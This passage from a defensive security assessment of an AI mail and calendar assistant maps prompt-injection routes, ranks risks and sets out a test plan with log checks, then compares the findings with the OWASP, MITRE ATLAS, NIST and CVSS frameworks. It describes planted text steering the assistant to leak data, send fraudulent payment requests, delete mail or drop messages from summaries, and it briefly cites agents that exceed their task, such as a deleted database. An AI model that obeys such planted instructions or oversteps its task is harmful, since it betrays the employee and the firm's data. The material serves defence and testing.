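The firm next has the harness ask for the employee's approval before it sends a message or invitation to an outsider. The rule must also cover mailing lists with even one outside member and new events whose details outsiders can see. The 18 remaining combinations can no longer succeed unattended, but each can still succeed if the employee approves the wrong message, which becomes more likely as approval fatigue sets in. If the firm had made only this change, the nine combinations that end in a web request could still have succeeded unattended.

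#### Opening a shared folder

If the firm lets clients edit a shared folder, files become a fourth source and the original count rises to 36. If the assistant could also write to that folder, the folder would be a fourth channel and the count would rise to 48. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack through a ticket system that automatically took in requests from the public. In a ticket, the attacker asked the agent to post login secrets in a comment that the public could read.

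#### Exposure and probability

The number of combinations measures exposure, which is how many routes are open to an attacker, not the probability of a theft. Going from 27 to 18 doesn't reduce the risk by a third, because some routes are much easier to use than others. Anyone can send the employee an email, but a malicious web page matters only if the assistant visits it.

The routes also aren't independent, because an attacker who steers the model once can try every store and channel in the same session. An assistant with only a mail tool would have just one combination of store and channel, yet it could leak the whole mailbox to an attacker who keeps sending messages until one works.

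The count does not show which change is best, either. Removing access to files would also leave 18 combinations, but the assistant would be much less useful. Removing the web tool would eliminate both a source and a channel, leaving 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The count is most useful for comparing versions of one deployment and for noticing when a small change, such as adding a shared folder, opens new routes.

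### Ranking and testing the remaining risks

Once the firm restricts web requests and requires approval for outside messages, five risks deserve the most attention. Their ranking depends on whether the harm can happen without anyone's approval, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much has to go wrong first. The ranking is a judgement, and a law firm might put leaks at the top.

1. A stranger's email leads the assistant to send a colleague a false request in the employee's name, such as new bank details for a supplier. The approval rule doesn't cover colleagues, and the firm may never recover the payment.
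2. The employee approves a message that leaks private data. This requires a mistake on her part, but nobody can recall the data afterwards.
3. Planted text leads to sabotage. The assistant deletes mail, cancels internal meetings or leaves an urgent message out of a summary. The combination count does not include this risk.
4. The assistant deletes the wrong messages by mistake, for example when the employee asks it to clear out old newsletters. The firm can restore them if it keeps backups and someone notices.
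5. Data leaves through a gap in the web restrictions. Nobody could reverse this either, but it requires a fault in ordinary code, which the firm can test.

Removing the delete and cancel functions would eliminate most of the third risk and all of the fourth, with little inconvenience to the employee. To address the first risk, the firm can require staff to confirm new bank details by telephone, whoever seems to have sent them.

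The firm should run its tests on separate accounts with invented data, including documents that contain a unique marker. In some tests, testers should insert the harmful tool call directly, as *Bounded Agents* proposes. In others, they should plant test instructions in outside content and repeat each attempt many times. They should judge the results from the accounts and network records, not from the assistant's reply.

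| Risk | Test | Log entry that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False request to a colleague | Send outside mail that proposes a payment change, then check the colleagues' test accounts | An internal message about payment from a run that had read a stranger's mail |
| Approved leak | Give staff realistic approval prompts, a few of which would send a marked document to the wrong person | An approved message to an address that came from outside text |
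| Sabotage | Insert delete and cancel calls into a run that should only produce a summary, and plant text telling the assistant to omit a message | A deletion or cancellation that the employee did not request, or a summary that omits a message the run had read |
| Accidental deletion | Request a clean-up of a mailbox where important and trivial messages look alike | A deletion that includes messages outside the request |
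| Web leak | Insert a web request whose address contains the marker | A request that contains the marker or goes to an unapproved address |

Each log entry needs the tool call's full arguments, the request that started the run and a list of the outside items in the context window, and the log must be stored where the assistant can't access it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a scenario in which an agent replies to an attacker's email with private data and then deletes the email. This is a reason to keep copies of outside items in the log, since a link to the deleted email would be useless. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the firm will also need the vendor's records of web requests.

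### Comparing the findings with published frameworks

#### The OWASP Top 10

In December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks and mitigations. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The firm can use the list to check for anything it has missed.

| OWASP category | In this deployment |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The false request, the approved leak and sabotage |
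| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Harmful deletions, cancellations and web requests |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The assistant has all of the employee's access to her accounts |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The vendor could change a tool after the assessment |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Does not apply, because no tool runs code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A planted email stays in the mailbox, so a later session may read it again |
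| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply, because the assistants have no direct link |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A colleague's assistant may act on a false message |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The employee approves a leak because the draft looks routine |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The assistant exceeds its task without an attacker |

The list includes several problems that the combination count leaves out. For example, one employee's assistant could send a false message that another employee's assistant then acts on. The firm should also repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes a tool.

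The categories don't always make clear where a finding belongs, so two assessors could classify the same accidental deletion differently. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses Replit's deleted database as its example of a rogue agent. But *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious, which fits an accident badly. OWASP's separate scoring guide describes an agent that misinterprets an instruction to clear a cache and deletes far too much, and classifies this as tool misuse.

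The order of the categories is equally unhelpful for setting priorities. Goal hijacking comes first in the Top 10, but the scoring guide puts goal manipulation last in a list that it says runs from most to least severe.

#### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and divides an attack into steps. The approved leak matches two techniques listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools" for collecting the data and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" for sending it out. The false request and the sabotage both involve "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Accidental deletion has no match because it involves no attacker.

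Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on these techniques, describes the exfiltration technique as misusing a tool that can perform write operations, such as sending mail or editing a document. A web fetch looks like a read operation, so an assessor who took that description literally could miss the web leak.

Shared names let the firm compare its log entries with incidents elsewhere. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that the Secure AI project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns to ATLAS to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. Tool calls are a chokepoint in the office assistant because the false request, the leaks and the deletions all require a tool call, whichever source the attacker used. A check on tool calls would still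 miss a misleading summary, which doesn't require one.

#### NIST and CAISI

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). CAISI wrote that some organisations already apply least privilege and zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network). It also mentioned newer methods, including the instruction hierarchy and designs built around trusted models.

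Least privilege supports removing the delete and cancel functions. Zero trust supports treating a colleague's message with some suspicion, which the firm's approval rule does not require. But the notice describes what organisations have begun to do, so a firm can't use it as a list of requirements.

CAISI's technical staff have also written about testing agents for hijacking, in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In February, NIST started a programme to develop standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

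### Where vulnerability scores fit badly

Security teams often prioritise software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk.

The office assistant's main weakness is hard to score because every tool works as its developers intended. When Microsoft (2023) introduced categories for AI vulnerabilities, it said that being able to inject part of a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. A list of known flaws would therefore omit the 27 combinations.

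Scorers can disagree even about a recognised flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak 9.3, or critical, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* rates it 7.5, or high. Both use version 3 of CVSS, in which the score depends partly on whether the harm extends beyond the component that has the flaw. The 7.5 is based on the assumption that it does not, and changing only that would raise the score to 8.6. Copilot reads mail, files and chats from several services, so an assessor could reasonably decide either way. Version 4.0 instead rates the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, which suits controllers better, though assessors still have to decide where the controller ends.

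A separate measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists an estimate of about 7 per cent for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026, higher than those for roughly 94 per cent of flaws. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier, so customers did not need to install a patch.

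#### A score for agents

OWASP's scoring guide, AIVSS version 0.8, adjusts a CVSS score for the way a firm uses an agent:

```
score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M
```

*B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and persistent memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or no mitigation to 0.67 for strong mitigation.

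Suppose a flaw in the office assistant has a base score of 7.5. An assessor might reasonably rate autonomy, control through ordinary language and unpredictable behaviour at 1 each, tools, context, traceability and memory at 0.5 each, and the other three factors at 0. *F* is then 5, and the final score is 8.7. Requiring approval for outside messages might halve the autonomy rating, which lowers the score to 8.6. If the assessor also counts approval as partial mitigation, with *M* at 0.83, the score is 7.1. All three scores are in the "high" band, although requiring approval reduced the number of unattended combinations from 18 to zero.

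OWASP warns against reading much into small differences between scores and advises firms to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. But seven of the guide's first eight worked examples are in the "critical" band, and the other misses it by a tenth of a point. The scores would give a firm with similar findings little help in deciding what to fix first.

The individual factors are more useful than the total score because they show what the firm could restrict. When a minor flaw gets a high score because of how a firm uses the agent, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's tools and autonomy instead of focusing on the flaw.
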